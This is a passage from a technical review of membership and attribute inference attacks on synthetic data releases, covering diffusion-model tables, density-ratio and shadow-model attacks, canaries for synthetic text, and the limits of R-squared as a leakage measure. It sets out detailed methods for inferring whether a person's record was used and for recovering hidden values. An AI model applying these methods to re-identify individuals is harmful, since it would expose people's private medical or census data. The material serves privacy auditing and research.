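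Entrants received 30 shadow models of each type with the membership answers. They then scored candidates, half of them members, for 20 more models during the competition and another 20 for the final ranking. All entrants had the target models' synthetic output, but only white-box entrants had the models themselves. The organisers ranked entries by TPR at an FPR of 10%, where random guessing scores 10%.

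| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | None announced |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues won all four tracks with the attack described above. On single tables, access to the parameters nearly doubled their score. Even at the winning score of 46%, about 18% of "member" verdicts would be wrong if members and non-members were equally common, and a much larger share would be wrong if members were rare.

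For single tables, an entry's score was the better of its results on TabDDPM and TabSyn. Most entrants attacked only TabDDPM, and the few who tried both did better on TabDDPM. The 46% therefore shows that TabDDPM leaks, but is little evidence of how much TabSyn does.

### What makes a diffusion model leak

*On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Vector Institute, varied the generators' settings, which the challenge had kept fixed. The study tested attacks on ClavaDDPM and TabDiff, another diffusion model, using the Czech bank transactions and records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. It ran Wu and colleagues' attack with and without access to the model's parameters. It also ran the runner-up from the single-table black-box track, which combines several attacks on the published rows.

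Longer training almost always increased leakage, and larger training sets reduced it sharply. When tests lengthened ClavaDDPM's training from 5,000 steps to 500,000, the gains in data quality shrank while the attacks kept improving. A publisher who trains until quality stops improving may therefore be giving up a lot of privacy for a very small gain in quality. Larger networks also leaked more. Batch size, the number of records processed at each step, had no consistent effect. Larger batches generally made ClavaDDPM leak more and TabDiff less.

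Publishing more rows also helped the attacker, as it does with IndHist. The effect was largest when ClavaDDPM was trained on a small table and generated ten times as many rows as that table contained. A hospital that tests a small release and later publishes a larger one from the same generator can't rely on the first result.

The study also tested whether an attacker needs good information about the generator. With ClavaDDPM as the target, the default attack used 20 shadow models for the bank data and seven for the diabetes data. Using only one shadow model reduced the white-box TPR by less than 0.03. Shadow models larger than the target or trained for longer worked nearly as well as exact copies. Shadow models trained for only 5,000 steps, compared with the target's 200,000, worked noticeably worse, and small shadow models failed on the diabetes data.

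The attacker also did not need accurate reference data. In one test on the bank data, the white-box attack weakened only slightly when the researchers shuffled every column of the attacker's records independently. The shuffling preserved how often each value occurred but destroyed every relationship between columns.

These results undermine the advice to protect a release by disclosing little about the generator. Withholding the parameters removes the strongest attacks, but hiding the training length or the network's exact size may add little protection. The results do not show that hiding the type of generator is useless, because the attacker in these tests knew which type to copy.

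Zamanlooy and colleagues also compared the attacks with distance checks. For ClavaDDPM, the share of synthetic rows closer to the training data than to the holdout records generally rose and fell with leakage when the training length or the size of the training set changed. For TabDiff, the share stayed near its ideal value in almost every test, even when the attacks became much more successful. The share also does not reflect the added risk of publishing more rows, because ten times as many rows from the same generator have about the same share of close ones but give the attacker ten times as much data.

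### Does a failed white-box attack cover weaker attackers?

An evaluator whose white-box attack has failed may argue that anyone with less access must fail too. For the best possible attacks, this is correct. Suppose someone has an attack B that works on the release S. An attacker who holds the parameters θ can draw a release of their own from the generator and run B on it. This gives the same TPR and FPR as before, so the best attack on the parameters is at least as good as the best attack on the release:

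max over A of Adv(A, θ) ≥ max over B of Adv(B, S)

Here Adv is the membership advantage. If the left side were proven to be at most 0.01, no attack on the release could have a larger advantage than that. But the evaluator has measured only one attack, A₀. Even with no sampling error, A₀'s advantage is only a lower bound on the left side, and it sets no upper limit on either side.

With the clinic's generator, IndHist, an attacker who has all the parameters but looks only at the share of women among the patients will do barely better than chance, while an attacker who has only the published rows but searches them for "Iceland" identifies the woman 63% of the time.

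Similarly, in the MIDST challenge's white-box track for linked tables, only the winning entry significantly outperformed random guessing. Yet *MIA-EPT* came second in the corresponding black-box track with a TPR of 20%, without using the target's parameters. The white-box entrants also had the synthetic rows, so they could have run the same attack.

An attack can also fail with full access to a generator that leaks. Wu and colleagues first tried SecMI, one of the strongest attacks on image diffusion models, on TabDDPM with access to its parameters, and it performed close to chance. A simpler attack, which measured the error for one fixed noise vector at a suitable timestep, reached an AUROC of 0.670. Their final attack used 2,100 error measurements per record, reached an AUROC of 0.787, and identified 45% of members at an FPR of 10%.

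Even the correct version of the argument has conditions. The first is that the release must come from the parameters alone. Publishers break this condition if they delete synthetic rows that lie too close to real ones, because they go back to the real data after training. Some software also breaks it by copying lists of categories or the smallest and largest values from the real table. Annamalai and colleagues found this in four of the six implementations they tested. An attack that examines only a neural network's weights would miss such a leak, even though it might be obvious to someone reading the release.

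The second condition is that the attacker with less access must not have an advantage elsewhere. Mahyar and colleagues gave their white-box attacker household data linked to other people's census records while developing the attack. The attacker still saw only one row about each candidate. For TabDiff on the Californian data, the TPR at an FPR of 10% rose from 51% to 75%. The same kind of information also raised the TPR of an attacker without the parameters, from 35% to 42% against TabDDPM. A white-box test without linked data therefore does not cover a release-only attacker who has it.

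An evaluator who has the generator's parameters can at least also run the known attacks that need only the released data, and report the best result from any attack. Ward and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum over many attacks because no attack they tested was consistently the strongest. Combining attacks can also help. On the bank data, the three components of the black-box runner-up's attack did significantly better than chance together, although none did on its own.

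TabSyn is the hardest of these generators to judge. It compresses each row into a short code and runs the diffusion process on the codes. Mahyar and colleagues had access to its parameters but identified only 11% to 14% of members at an FPR of 10%, and linked data barely helped. They suggest that compression removes most of the traces of individual records. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether TabSyn is more resistant or researchers have put less effort into attacking models of its kind. Zamanlooy and colleagues excluded such models from their study because nobody has yet developed a strong attack on them. TabSyn's near-chance results don't rule out a stronger attack, since SecMI also performed near chance on TabDDPM.

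## Membership attacks that use only the released rows

An outsider who downloads a synthetic table doesn't see the generator's parameters, so they can only search the published rows for evidence that a particular person's record was in the training data. Researchers have developed four main ways to do this. Each uses the published rows to compute a score for that person, but they differ in what the attacker needs beforehand.

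| Attack | Needed besides the release | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Nothing | A released row lies close to the candidate |
| Density ratio | Reference data | Released rows are more crowded around the candidate than real records are |
| Shadow models | Reference data and the generator's algorithm | The release looks like those made with the candidate's record |
| Prediction error | Reference data and the generator's algorithm | Models fitted to the release predict the candidate's values unusually well |

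Strictly speaking, attacks that use shadow models or prediction error need more than the released rows, because the attacker must be able to run the generator's algorithm while preparing the attack.

### Distance to the nearest released row

The simplest attack finds the released row most like the candidate's record and classifies the candidate as a member if the two are close. The idea is that a generator that has memorised its training data tends to produce rows near those records. Some variants instead count the released rows within a fixed radius of the candidate's record.

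Unlike the distance checks that vendors run, which give one verdict on the whole release, the attack scores each candidate separately.

Distance can mislead the attacker because it also depends on how common a record is. Suppose the attacker rescales the HIV clinic's columns so that one unit is one standard deviation. (The distances are invented.) A 40-year-old Englishman with a typical weight and CD4 count has never been to the clinic, but the nearest released row is only 0.2 units from his record because the clinic treats many men like him. The patient born in Iceland is in the data, and her nearest row is 0.9 units away. It would have been 1.6 units away without her record. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack wrongly labels him a member and her a non-member.

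An attacker with reference data can correct for this by also measuring each person's distance to the nearest real record in that data. If that distance is 0.2 for the man and 1.7 for the woman, the release is no closer to him than the reference data is, but it is 0.8 units closer to her.

Without such a correction, the attack makes unusual people look safe. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the records of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, using a neural generator called TVAE. One small cluster of patients took a particular kind of blood-pressure drug. These patients appeared less exposed than the rest under most of the older attacks, but an attack that used reference data worked significantly better on them than on patients in general.

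The result of a distance attack also depends on how the variables are scaled. If the attacker replaces CD4 counts with their logarithms, a different row may become the nearest one, even though the data contain the same information.

### Dividing by how common the record is

The attack that van Breugel and colleagues proposed, called DOMIAS, addresses both problems. The attacker estimates how densely the released rows cluster around the candidate's record x, and divides this by the density of real records at the same point:

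Score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_S is the density of the release and p_R is the density of the reference data. In practice the attacker fits a smooth curve or a neural network to each dataset, but counting similar rows shows the idea. Suppose the clinic releases 1,000 rows and the attacker holds 10,000 reference records:

| Candidate | Similar rows in the release | Similar reference records | Ratio |
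|---|---|---|---|
| Englishman, non-member | 60 of 1,000 | 600 of 10,000 | 0.06 / 0.06 = 1 |
| Patient born in Iceland, member | 6 of 1,000 | 20 of 10,000 | 0.006 / 0.002 = 3 |

An attacker who looked only at the release would score the man ten times higher than the woman, but the ratio of the two densities ranks her above him. Converting the data to logarithms does not change this ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor at any given point. This is exact only for the true densities, and estimates of them can still depend on how the attacker encodes the data.

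A ratio of 3 is weaker evidence than it may appear. If the release contained no trace of any individual, it would still have two rows like the woman's on average, and six or more about 1.7% of the time by chance. About the same share of equally unusual non-members would therefore score at least as high as she does. The surplus might also arise because the clinic treats more women like her than the hospitals in the reference data do, or because the generator memorised a different patient who resembles her.

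Van Breugel and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on Californian housing data. When TVAE was trained on only 500 records, DOMIAS clearly beat the older attacks, and most of its advantage came from the reference data rather than from the neural network that estimated the densities. The attacks did better when the generator trained for longer or on fewer records. With large training sets, every attack's score fell to almost 0.5. The researchers note that such an average could hide successful attacks on a few people, and they say that DOMIAS "should not be used as a certificate for data privacy".

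Earlier results support that warning. In a 2020 competition on synthetic data, no entrant's membership attack beat random guessing on even half of the datasets. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that such weak attacks had given a false impression of safety.

Whether a real attacker would have reference data depends on the release. A publisher can't control what similar data other people hold, and an insurer attacking a hospital's cancer dataset may have records of its own. Van Breugel and colleagues also found that reference data helped even when it came from a moderately different population, and that rough summary statistics were better than having no reference information. *Finding Connections* argues, however, that comparable real data may not exist for several linked tables, and that this is often why someone publishes a synthetic version. A hospital with a single table of common measurements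 should assume that the attacker has reference data.

### Adding the candidate to the reference data

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. It measures whether the release is unusually dense at the candidate's record, whereas the attacker wants to know whether that record influenced the release. Their attack, Gen-LRA, works like this:

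1. The attacker estimates the density of the reference data, p_R.
2. They add the candidate's record x to the reference data and estimate the density again, giving p_R+x.
3. They find the k released rows nearest to the candidate, usually ten.
4. They measure how much more probable the added record makes those rows:

Score(x) = Σ [ log p_R+x(s) − log p_R(s) ], summed over the k nearest rows s

If the density estimate places a small bump K around each record, and there are m reference records, this is approximately

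Score(x) ≈ 1/(m + 1) × Σ [ K(s − x) / p_R(s) − 1 ]

A released row therefore raises the score most when it is close to the candidate and in a region where real records are rare. Suppose the attacker has 999 reference records, and a released row is close enough to the candidate for K to be 1.2. If the reference density there is 0.02, the row adds (60 − 1)/1,000 = 0.059 to the score. In a crowded region with a density of 0.4, an equally close row adds only 0.002.

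Gen-LRA is also closer to DOMIAS than the criticism suggests. The two methods use similar ratios, but Gen-LRA evaluates its ratio at several released rows instead of at the candidate. A non-member who closely resembles a memorised patient will still score high, because the same released rows are near both of them.

Using several rows helps in some cases. In a simulation with forty columns, Ward and colleagues made about half of the released rows by copying training records and adding noise. When the noise was below about 0.7 standard deviations per column, the distance attack, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA with one row all had AUROCs of about 0.69. With more noise, the AUROCs of the distance attack and DOMIAS fell, while Gen-LRA with ten rows still detected members. From about 1.5 standard deviations upward, every attack performed at chance, even though about half of the released rows were still noisy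 copies of training records.

The paper's conclusion that any release-only attack must fail at that point doesn't follow, because an attack could use direction instead of distance. With so much noise in forty columns, a copy is usually no closer to its original than an unrelated row is, but its direction from the centre of the data is still noticeably similar to the original's. A rough calculation suggests that an attack based on direction would have an AUROC of about 0.6 with noise of 1.5 standard deviations.

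### Rehearsing the attack with shadow models

Distance and density attacks rely on a guess about what memorisation looks like. An attacker who can run the generator can learn it from examples. Stadler and colleagues introduced the general method for synthetic tables:

1. The attacker draws many samples from the reference data and adds the candidate's record to half of them.
2. They run the generator on every sample, which gives a set of practice releases with known answers.
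3. They summarise each practice release as a list of numbers.
4. They train a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the candidate's record was in the sample.
5. They summarise the real release in the same way and apply the classifier to it.

The classifier can use only the information that the summaries preserve. Stadler and colleagues used averages, value counts and correlations, which describe the release as a whole. Houssiau and colleagues instead count how many rows match the candidate on various subsets of columns. For the patient born in Iceland, one count might include all rows with her birthplace, another all women of her age, and another all rows that match her sex, birthplace and weight. A single person's record affects these counts much more than it affects a column average.

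The classifier learns how this particular person's record changes the release, so the attack doesn't mistake a common record for a memorised one. It still tends to do better on unusual records, which usually change the release more. But the attacker must repeat most of the work for each candidate. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) needed 1,200 runs of the generator for one attack, and reference data 10 to 50 times larger than the training set.

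Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, a vendor whose generator was among those they tested. They compared attacks on pairs of generator and dataset, using 1,000 training records each time. They counted a leak as detected if the AUROC was above 0.5 in every repetition, usually four. With four repetitions, random guessing would meet this criterion about one time in sixteen.

| Attack | Combinations with a detected leak |
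|---|---|
| DOMIAS | 22 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical record | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, most unusual record | 19 of 21 |

On US census data generated by SynthPop, a widely used statistical generator, DOMIAS had an average AUROC of 0.595. The shadow-model attack had an AUROC of 0.669 for a typical record and 0.790 for the most unusual one.

*ReMIA* proposes a test of the same name for evaluators, which takes two runs of the generator instead of 1,200. The evaluator runs the generator on two different samples and trains a classifier to tell the two releases apart. If the classifier can also tell which sample a real record came from, the releases contain traces of individual records. Across generators and datasets, the results correlated closely with those of DOMIAS (a rank correlation of 0.91), but only weakly with those of the shadow-model attack on the most unusual record (0.17). A good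 score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the person most at risk is protected.

More computing doesn't guarantee a successful attack. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024) ran Houssiau and colleagues' attack with 4,000 practice releases against the generator Private-GSD. The attack took almost nine days and had an AUROC of 0.498. The paper's own attack, designed for generators that work from small frequency tables, had an AUROC of 0.612 after six minutes and 50 practice releases.

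### Attacking releases that passed the distance checks

Yao and colleagues used these stronger attacks to test whether distance checks give any useful warning. They applied three checks together. The best known measures the distance from each released row to its nearest training record and takes the 5th percentile. The release passes if this value is at least as large as the same figure for holdout records. The second does the same with the ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training records. The third counts exact copies.

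For the older generators, the researchers ran an extended version of Houssiau and colleagues' attack with 1,000 shadow models per candidate. They attacked 100 unusual records in each of nine combinations of generator and dataset. To make the training data without the candidate, they replaced that record with a holdout record and changed nothing else. With 1,000 test releases, the standard error of an AUROC at chance (0.5) is about 0.018, so a score of 0.6 is very unlikely to be luck.

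| | Older generators | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | IndHist, BayNet, CTGAN | TabDDPM, ClavaDDPM |
| Data | US census, UK census, Portuguese bank marketing | Czech bank transactions |
| Releases that passed | All of them in seven of nine combinations; 88% for BayNet on the UK census and 99.6% for BayNet on the Portuguese bank data | All 20 |
| Attack results | In most combinations, an AUROC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the records and at least 0.8 for some | Without the parameters, over 5% of members identified with no false positives in most releases |

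The tests on the diffusion models used Wu and colleagues' attack instead, with 200 members and 200 non-members for each release. If the scores were unrelated to membership, the ten highest would all belong to members only about once in a thousand tries. Identifying more than 5% of members (more than ten) with no false positives is therefore strong evidence of a leak. When the attacker also had the model's parameters, this share rose above 20% for every TabDDPM release and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM releases.

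The checks were not useful even when some releases failed them. With BayNet on the UK census, the attack did just as well on the releases that passed as on all the releases. With BayNet on the US census, every release passed at any cut-off between 0% and 10%, so moving the cut-off from 5% within that range made no difference.

Some researchers use the average distance as a graded measure of privacy instead of a pass-or-fail threshold. If it measured privacy well, releases farther from the training data would be harder to attack, and the correlation between distance and attack success would be strongly negative. For the diffusion models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. None was strongly negative, but ten releases per model are too few to conclude much more.

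The most exposed record among the older generators was the census record from "Holland-Netherlands", for which the trained attack had an AUROC of 0.94. Simply searching the releases for that value would have done better, with an AUROC of 0.96.

The study's main attacks required the generator's algorithm, so they don't measure what someone without it could learn. But anyone could have searched for the Dutch value.

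### Predicting one column from the others

In *MIA-EPT*, the attacker uses models fitted to the released rows to predict each value in the candidate's record from the others. If the generator memorised the record, the released rows should preserve the relationships between its values, and the predictions should be unusually accurate.

Suppose the predicted CD4 count for the patient born in Iceland is 430 using a release made without her record and 300 using one made with it. Her real count is 180, so including her record reduces the error from 250 to 120. A typical patient's error may be only 40 in either case. A rule that treats small errors as a sign of membership would therefore tend to label people with predictable values as members, just as the distance attack tends to label people with common records.

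*MIA-EPT* handles this by training a classifier on shadow models. For each column, the classifier can use the person's real value, the prediction, the size of the error, the error as a share of the real value, and, for categorical columns, whether the prediction was right. From the real values, it can learn that an error of 120 is small for someone with such a low count. All fifteen of the best-performing combinations of these inputs listed in the paper include the real values.

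The attack identified 22.0% of members at an FPR of 10% for ClavaDDPM and 15.0% for TabSyn, compared with 10% for guessing. Wu and colleagues' attack without the parameters identified 22.4% for ClavaDDPM. The *MIA-EPT* figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because they are the best results on the paper's test models from many combinations of classifier and inputs. In the MIDST competition, where the organisers hid the answers, *MIA-EPT* still reached 20.0% on linked tables.

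The attack's first step uses auxiliary real data to train the shadow models, although the paper's conclusion describes the attack as working without such data. Its actual advantage over Wu and colleagues' attack is that the attacker doesn't have to train a new diffusion model on each release.

A prediction attack misses a leak that does not affect the relationships between columns. IndHist fills every column independently, so a model fitted to its rows learns almost nothing from the other columns and predicts the most common birthplace, England, for everyone. It gets the Icelandic patient's birthplace wrong whether or not her record was used, even if "Iceland" appears in the release.

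### Why no attack is always the strongest

Ward and colleagues compared ten of these attacks in their *Synth-MIA* benchmark, using 48 datasets and nine types of generator. The attacker had the release and sometimes reference data, but knew nothing about the generator, so the benchmark left out attacks that use shadow models. They ranked the attacks from 1 (best) to 10 on each release, so an attack that did no better or worse than the others would average 5.5.

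| Attack | Average rank by AUROC | Average rank by TPR with no false positives | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPI | 3.60 | 6.52 | 0.12 |
| Gen-LRA | 4.00 | 3.72 | 27.14 |
| Distance, corrected with reference data | 4.57 | 4.20 | 0.15 |
| Distance | 4.93 | 5.03 | 0.14 |
| DOMIAS | 5.23 | 4.59 | 0.53 |

The Data Plagiarism Index (DPI) pools the released rows with the reference data, finds the candidate's nearest neighbours, and compares how many are synthetic with how many are real. Of the ten attacks, it had the best average rank by AUROC but the worst when no false positives were allowed. It probably did badly on the second measure because a count of a few neighbours can take only a few values, so some non-members will tie with members for the top score.

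Gen-LRA was the best attack by AUROC on 25.4% of the releases, more often than any other, but every attack was the best on at least some. Attacks that look for one very close row work better when the generator produces near-copies of training records, while attacks that combine evidence from several rows work better when memorisation is looser. RealTabFormer, a language-model generator, often produces near-copies, and it leaked the most on average. An attacker who doesn't know how a generator memorises can't tell in advance which attack will work best.

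The benchmark therefore reports the highest score from any attack on each release, but this also selects for luck. Suppose ten attacks run on a release that leaks nothing, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. If their scores are independent, the highest AUROC will average about 0.52. A dataset of 500 records, divided as in the benchmark, leaves 400 members and only 50 non-members, and the highest score would then average about 0.57. (Real attacks on the same release give related scores, so the effect is somewhat smaller.)

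For PATE-GAN, a generator meant to satisfy differential privacy with an ε of 1, the highest AUROC averaged 0.536. Some, and perhaps most, of the excess over 0.5 could come from picking the highest score. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the strongest attack on one set of candidates and reporting its score on another.

### Synthetic text and the choice of canary

Organisations also train language models on private text, such as messages or medical notes, and publish new text the models generate. To test such a release, an evaluator can plant a canary, an invented record that should be easy to detect if the system leaks. The evaluator trains the model with and without the canary, and an attacker tries to tell which text came from the model trained with it.

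Evaluators who attack the model directly usually choose canaries with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as a string of unrelated words. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) confirms that these attacks improve as perplexity rises, but finds that canaries with higher perplexity have less influence on the synthetic text the model generates.

Suppose, for example, that training on a canary raises the probability that the model would write it from 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 1 in 10²⁰. Anyone who can query the model for that probability sees it rise by a factor of 10²⁰, which is overwhelming evidence that the canary was in the training data. But the canary is still far too improbable to appear in a million published texts, so someone who has only those texts will almost certainly see no difference. A test with such canaries could therefore make the published text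 look safe even if it leaks information about records that are more ordinary.

Very ordinary canaries have the opposite weakness, since the model would generate similar sentences even without training on them. *The Canary's Echo* therefore proposes canaries that begin like typical text and end in something improbable. The model often generates such openings, and it may then continue with the memorised ending.

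An attacker can look for these traces by fitting a simple language model to the published text and measuring the canary's probability under that model. As with tables, the attacker needs a comparison, such as text from models trained without the canary, to tell whether that probability is unusually high.

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that popular methods for generating tables with language models reproduce memorised strings. Attacks that treat each value as a number can miss such a leak. If a patient weighs 71.384 kg, a distance attack treats released weights of 71.384 kg and 71.385 kg as almost equally close, although only the exact match suggests that the model memorised the digits.

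## Attribute inference and what R-squared measures

In attribute inference, the attacker guesses a hidden value in a person's record, such as the CD4 count of the HIV patient born in Iceland. Evaluators often score these guesses with R-squared, which can be high when nothing has leaked and low when hundreds of patients are exposed.

### Predicting the hidden column

The standard attack, which Stadler and colleagues introduced for synthetic tables, treats the release as training data:

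1. The attacker sorts the columns into those they know about the target (age, sex, birthplace and weight) and the one they want (CD4 count).
2. They train a model on the released rows to predict the hidden column from the known ones.
3. They enter the target's known values and take the model's output as their guess.
4. An evaluator, who has the real records, repeats this for many targets and compares the guesses with the truth.

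Almost any predictive model will do. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier and treats each column in turn as the hidden one. If the hidden column is a category, such as birthplace, evaluators usually report the share of correct guesses. If it is a number, they often report R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a person's real value, ŷᵢ is the attacker's guess, and ȳ is the mean of the real values. The fraction divides the attacker's total squared error by the total squared error from guessing the mean for everybody. Perfect guesses give an R² of 1, and guesses only as accurate as the mean give 0.

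R² can be negative, despite its name, because an attack's guesses can be less accurate than guessing the mean for everyone. The table shows three invented attacks on the four clinic patients, whose mean CD4 count is 490.

| Real CD4 count | Fair guesses | 700 for everyone | Always 300 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 560 | 700 | 920 |
| 410 | 450 | 700 | 710 |
| 180 | 300 | 700 | 480 |
| 750 | 650 | 700 | 1,050 |
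| **R²** | **0.84** | **−0.94** | **−0.93** |

The last two attacks have almost the same R², but an attacker who learned of the constant error of 300 could subtract it and recover every value exactly. A generator that shifts a column's average can cause such an error. Guesses with a negative R² are therefore poor as they stand but may still contain information about the real values. The correlation between guesses and real values, which is 1 in the last column, would have shown this.

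### Three hundred exact values

Suppose an attack on the hospital with 30,000 patients recovers the exact laboratory value of 300 of them and guesses the mean for everyone else. If those 300 patients have typical values, they account for 1% of the total squared deviation from the mean, and the attack removes only that part:

R² = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01

An attack whose guesses correlated at 0.1 with the truth for every patient could also have an R² of 0.01. It would reduce the typical error by about 0.5%, which is of little use.

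If the first attacker drew random values from the column for the other 29,700 patients instead of guessing the mean, R² would fall to −0.98, although the same 300 patients would be exposed. If those 300 were outliers, each three standard deviations from the mean, and the attacker guessed the mean for the rest, R² would be 0.09, and the attack would still look weak.

In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) propose attaching a confidence score to each guess and measuring how often the most confident guesses are right. They point out that many real attacks succeed only on a few people. For example, a well-known attack on Netflix data re-identified 2 of 50 targets with high confidence. In more than a quarter of their attacks on moderately anonymised data, their measure indicated a risk where the usual average did not.

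### A high R-squared without a leak

Suppose another blood measure explains 80% of the variance in CD4 count among HIV patients generally, and the attacker knows each target's value for that measure. A release that preserves this relationship lets the attacker predict CD4 counts with an R² of about 0.8. The predictions would be just as good for patients at another hospital, whose records were not used to produce the release.

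In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of attribute attacks, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) give a real example. On synthetic US census data, their attack scored 90 out of 100 at recovering the "education-num" column. The attacker already knew each person's level of education, and the hidden column is essentially the same information written as a number.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) argues that many published attacks succeed because the hidden attribute can be predicted from the others. Survey statisticians call this imputation and have long used it to fill in missing answers. An attribute attacker does the same thing with one extra resource, which in this study was a model trained on the target's data. To measure what the model contributes, the attack must be compared with imputation by someone who has similar records but no model.

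One study compared four attacks on models trained on census and Texas hospital records. In most tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. The best attack guessed people's race in the census data correctly 83% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation.

The model was more useful to attackers who had little data of their own. In another test, the attacker picked the 100 hospital patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic, from a population that was 28% Hispanic. The table shows how many picks were right.

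| The attacker's own records | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| With queries to the model | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| With the model's parameters | 64 | 51 | 50 |

For an attacker with only 50 records, access to the model's parameters doubled the success rate. To find out whether individual records had leaked, Jayaraman and Evans removed the patients whom the attack exposed most, about 39 on average, from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, so the attack had mostly used patterns that the model learned from other patients.

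### Comparing members with holdout records

An attack's success on members can have several causes, and the choice of baseline determines which of them remain in the result.

| Baseline | What success above the baseline includes |
|---|---|
| Guessing the mean | Everything that the known columns reveal, including common knowledge |
| Imputation from the attacker's own data | Anything the release adds, including population patterns |
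| The same attack on holdout records | The effect of members' own records on the release |

When the attacker guesses a member's CD4 count, the guess can draw on population patterns and on traces of that member's record. For a holdout patient, the same model can draw only on the patterns. If the data holder split the patients at random, the patterns help equally with both groups on average, so the difference isolates the traces:

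Leakage = R² on members − R² on holdout records

In the example with the second blood measure, the difference is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If the generator had memorised some records, R² might be 0.9 for members and 0.8 for holdout patients, and the difference of 0.1 would be evidence of a leak. This comparison measures the extra exposure from being in the data, which is what Jordon and colleagues ask about and what differential privacy limits.

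Comparing an attack with a weak baseline can make an ordinary inference look like a privacy breach. Francis and Wagner discuss a 2014 attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack's precision was 22% better than that of a baseline that used only how common each value was, but only 3% better than that of the same attack on held-out patients. The original study included the test on held-out patients but did not identify it as the better baseline.

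A similar dispute arose over the 2010 US census. A Census Bureau official argued that an attack on the published tables could infer people's race and ethnicity accurately. Francis then showed that assigning everyone the majority group of their census block was even more accurate.

The difference in R² between members and holdout records is still an average, so it can miss a small number of exposed people. Suppose R² is 0.8 for holdout patients, and the release also reveals the exact values of 1% of members. This raises the members' R² by only 0.002. With 10,000 patients in each group and normally distributed values, the standard error of the difference is about 0.005, so the leak would be too small to detect. With 200 in each group, the standard error would be about 0.036.

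Counting exact recoveries works much better here. If CD4 counts have a standard deviation of 200, the attack will be right to the nearest whole number for about 45 of 10,000 holdout patients by luck, and for about 145 of 10,000 members. That difference is far too large to be chance.

Francis and Wagner argue that even the holdout comparison can set too low a baseline, because the attack on non-members uses an anonymised table, and anonymisation usually weakens the patterns in the data. For their baseline, they instead use the best available method to predict the target's value from the original data with only that person's record removed.

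This stricter baseline can hide a leak, however. Suppose R² is 0.5 for members, 0.3 for holdout patients and 0.8 for the best predictor trained on the original data. Members' own records clearly affected the release, but the attack still does worse than the strict baseline. The holdout comparison shows whether being in the data increased a person's exposure, while the strict baseline shows only whether the attacker learned more than perfect knowledge of everyone else would allow.

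*How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (Snoke, 2026) points out that if the data cover a whole population, as in a national census, there is no holdout group to compare R² or accuracy against. The data holder can still change one person's value, run the generator again and test whether an attacker can detect the change.

### Solving for the secret values

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, use this kind of test. They pick a random person whose known values are unique in the data, replace the person's secret yes-or-no value with the result of a coin toss, and generate the release. Population patterns cannot help the attacker guess a coin toss, so accuracy reliably above 50% is evidence of a leak.

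Their attack does not train a predictor. The attacker knows every column except the secret one for everybody in the original data, and solves for all the secret values together. Suppose the clinic had only three patients, and the secret is whether each has a low CD4 count (1 for yes, 0 for no):

- A is a woman born in Iceland.
- B is a woman born in Poland.
- C is a man born in Poland.

In the release, half of the women and none of the people born in Poland have a low count. If the real data have the same proportions, then A + B = 1 and B + C = 0. B and C must both be 0, so A, the woman from Iceland, has the low count.

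A real release reproduces such statistics only approximately, so the attacker looks for the values that fit best. They form many groups, each defined by two known values, such as women born in Poland. For each group j, they count its share gⱼ of the n real records and the share sⱼ of its released rows that have the secret value. They then choose a number tᵢ between 0 and 1 for every person i to minimise

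Σⱼ | gⱼ × sⱼ − (1/n) × Σ tᵢ |, where the inner sum covers the people in group j

The product gⱼ × sⱼ estimates the share of all real records that belong to group j and have the secret value. The inner sum gives the same share according to the attacker's solution. The attacker rounds the target's tᵢ to 0 or 1.

This attack exploits the accuracy that makes a release useful. Each statistic reveals little on its own, but thousands of accurate ones leave few possible solutions. The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 records at a time from a Californian census survey and from San Francisco fire department calls, and played the game 500 times. The table shows the attack's accuracy against RAP, a generator designed to match statistics of the real data.

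| Rows published | Census survey | Fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

With a million rows, the attack was 9.6 and 4.8 percentage points more accurate on the two datasets than earlier attacks. The targets needed a unique combination of known values but did not otherwise have to be outliers, so ordinary records can leak too. When the researchers used a differentially private version of RAP with an ε of 10, accuracy on the census survey fell to about 49%, no better than chance.

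The attack requires a lot of prior knowledge. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher argue that an attacker could have this knowledge when an agency publishes several versions of the same data, such as real records without the sensitive column and a synthetic table that includes it.

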